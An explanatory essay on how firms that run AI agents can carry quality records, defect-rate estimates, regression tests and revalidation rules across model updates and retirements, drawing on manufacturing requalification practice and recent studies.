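If the defect rate were still 2%, the firm would find six or more defects in 100 tasks only about 1.5% of the time, so a low weight looks right here. But the new results are often inconclusive. If the rate had doubled to 4%, the firm would still find five or fewer defects about 79% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

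It would be better to choose the weight from how much earlier updates changed the defect rate. If τ is the standard deviation of the change from one version to the next, the weight that gives the most precise estimate is roughly

w = 1 / (1 + n₀τ² / (p(1 − p)))

where p is the defect rate. With p at 2% and 1,000 old tasks, a weight of 0.2 is right if updates typically move the rate by about 0.9 points. If they move it by 0.2 points, the weight should be about 0.83, and if they move it by 2 points, about 0.05.

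Few firms could estimate τ from their own reviews. With 400 reviews of each version, chance alone typically makes the two measured rates differ by about one point, which is as large as the change the firm is trying to measure. To estimate τ, a firm would need results from many updates, data shared with other firms, or tasks it can rerun and score automatically. It may also need a different weight for each kind of work, because the update from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average for knowledge questions and lowered it for mathematics.

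An old record can also make a new version look worse than it is, because updates often raise average accuracy. The five updates within a model family that Sheng and Lu studied raised it by 4 to 20 points. If the new version's true defect rate were 1%, an old record of 2% would keep the firm's estimate too high, and the firm might go on paying for reviews it no longer needed. Its control chart would not correct the estimate, because the chart's lower limit is zero and no week's defect rate can fall below that.

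### The factory's reply

Manufacturing contracts for important parts commonly require the supplier to announce a new material, machine or factory in advance. The customer then requalifies the part by testing samples from the changed process before using the new parts in production. The drawing, measuring equipment and test procedure all remain valid, so the customer can reuse them.

A model retirement notice resembles a supplier's change notice, but the customer can't tell from it what to retest. A manufacturer who learns that a supplier has switched to a new glue can test the joints and probably skip remeasuring the dimensions. A firm whose provider replaces a model can't narrow its tests this way. The failure to find a general warning sign suggests that the firm can't easily work out for itself which tasks to retest, so it has to requalify the new model on every kind of task it cares about.

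#### Pinned versions

The firm can put off requalification by pinning a version, which means requesting a particular dated model instead of the newest one. This stops a new release from changing the process before the firm is ready. Pinning doesn't prevent bugs like those in Sonnet 4, and it works only until the provider retires that version.

A manufacturer whose supplier discontinues a part can sometimes buy a last large batch. The nearest equivalent for a commercial model is dedicated capacity, which OpenAI may provide to some developers after a model's shutdown date. The firm could also download a model and run it on its own computers indefinitely. Either choice keeps the firm's past quality records useful, but its model will fall behind newer ones.

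#### Regression test sets

A regression test set is a fixed collection of tasks with known right answers, which a firm runs on each new version. Tursio, which makes a search tool for business databases, wrote its instructions for GPT-4-32k, and that model passed all its tests. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that new instructions raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%. For example, the new instructions explicitly told the model to infer some database filters, which the old ones had expected it to do without being told.

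Tursio's engineers had rewritten the instructions after seeing these failures, so the 100% doesn't mean that the new model was as reliable as the old one on other questions. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that such tests protect only the current workload, so they built a second set of 110 questions, drawn from hundreds of customers' workloads and sorted by difficulty.

Teams tend to build test sets from past failures, but a regression happens on a task that the old version did correctly. The firm should therefore include a random sample of past successes. If the new version did worse on 5% of these tasks, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it did worse on 1%, the sample would miss them all about 37% of the time. The firm should also run each task several times, since single runs missed more than half of the reliable regressions between GPT versions.

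#### Rules for revalidation

Some researchers propose formal rules for requalifying agents. The strictest are in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), which is written for financial institutions. When an agent's underlying model changes, the institution must suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and keep the agent out of use until it passes a new validation. A change to the agent's instructions also requires validation.

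For the riskiest agents, a new baseline needs at least 500 sample runs, and people must check at least a tenth of them. That minimum is 50 checks, or one week of the imaginary firm's reviews. Even if all 50 were clean, the rule of three would rule out only a defect rate above about 6%. The baseline records what the agent's written reasoning normally looks like, so that the institution can spot a departure from it. It doesn't measure how often the agent is wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their system on 17 simulated agents with artificial data, and the simulation didn't include a model update.

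*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, also recommends blocking a new model until the team has re-established its baseline. It advises changing one thing at a time so that the team can tell which change caused a fault. The team first tests the new model with the old instructions and only then revises the instructions. Tursio's engineers worked in this order.

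Chishti and colleagues would set a separate pass mark for each kind of risk. In their example, a new version must pass 95% of the tests on database code, put every structured output in the right format and commit no security violations. An improvement in one category can't make up for a failure in another, which guards against regressions that the average hides. But they admit that they chose the thresholds by intuition in their own trial, which had only 25 prompts.

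All three proposals are easier to follow if the old version stays available during the tests, because the firm can keep its agents working and compare the two versions on the same tasks. Once the old version is unavailable, the firm has to either pause its agents during testing or run them on an untested version.

### What survives an update

| Record | Does it survive? | What can still go wrong |
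|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Yes | They may refer to tools or formats that have changed |
| Recorded preferences | Yes | The new version may interpret them differently |
| Incident reports | Yes | The same hazard may cause trouble more or less often |
| Error rates | Only with a reduced weight | Nobody may know the right weight |
| Control limits | No | Old limits can cause false alarms or hide a decline |
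| Reviewers' sense of where the agent fails | No | Reviewers may keep looking in the old places |

After a model update, records about the work still apply, but most records of how the agent behaved don't. A boss who wanted one-page summaries still wants them, and a database shared by development and the live site is still dangerous. Badagi and colleagues recommend turning every incident into a permanent test case, which makes a record of one version's failure useful for testing the next.

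A firm should keep its own copies of its quality records. OpenAI scheduled its dashboard for running evaluations and its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. A team that kept its only test set on the dashboard could lose it even if its model stayed the same.

Reviewers' habits are the hardest of these records to reset. Someone who has learned that the agents mishandle credit notes will keep checking them, even if the new version handles credit notes well and has started to misread dates. For the first few weeks after an update, the firm should therefore choose most of its reviews at random rather than on reviewers' hunches.

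### Testing the value of old records

Researchers could measure how much of a quality record survives an update by having several versions do the same work:

1. Collect 1,000 past tasks of each kind, with answers that people have checked.
2. Have every version do all the tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each update, estimate the new version's defect rate from its results on 100 of the tasks and the old version's full record, using different weights.
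4. Compare each estimate with the new version's actual rate on the other 900 tasks.

If a weight near 1 for past records gave the best estimates for invoice matching after nearly every update, firms could carry most of their invoice records forward. If the best weight was near zero, they would need a new baseline after each update. If it varied widely between updates, no fixed weight would be safe, and firms would have to rely on test cases and fresh reviews.

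The researchers could also test the supplier's notice by having engineers read the provider's release notes before each comparison and predict which kinds of task would get worse. If the engineers did no better than chance, a firm could use a notice to decide when to requalify its agents, but not which tasks to check most closely.

Researchers can study how model updates affect past quality records without waiting for new updates. Anthropic is keeping six versions of Opus, from 4.5 to 5.5, available until the oldest retires on 22 January 2027, so researchers who start before then could study five updates at once.
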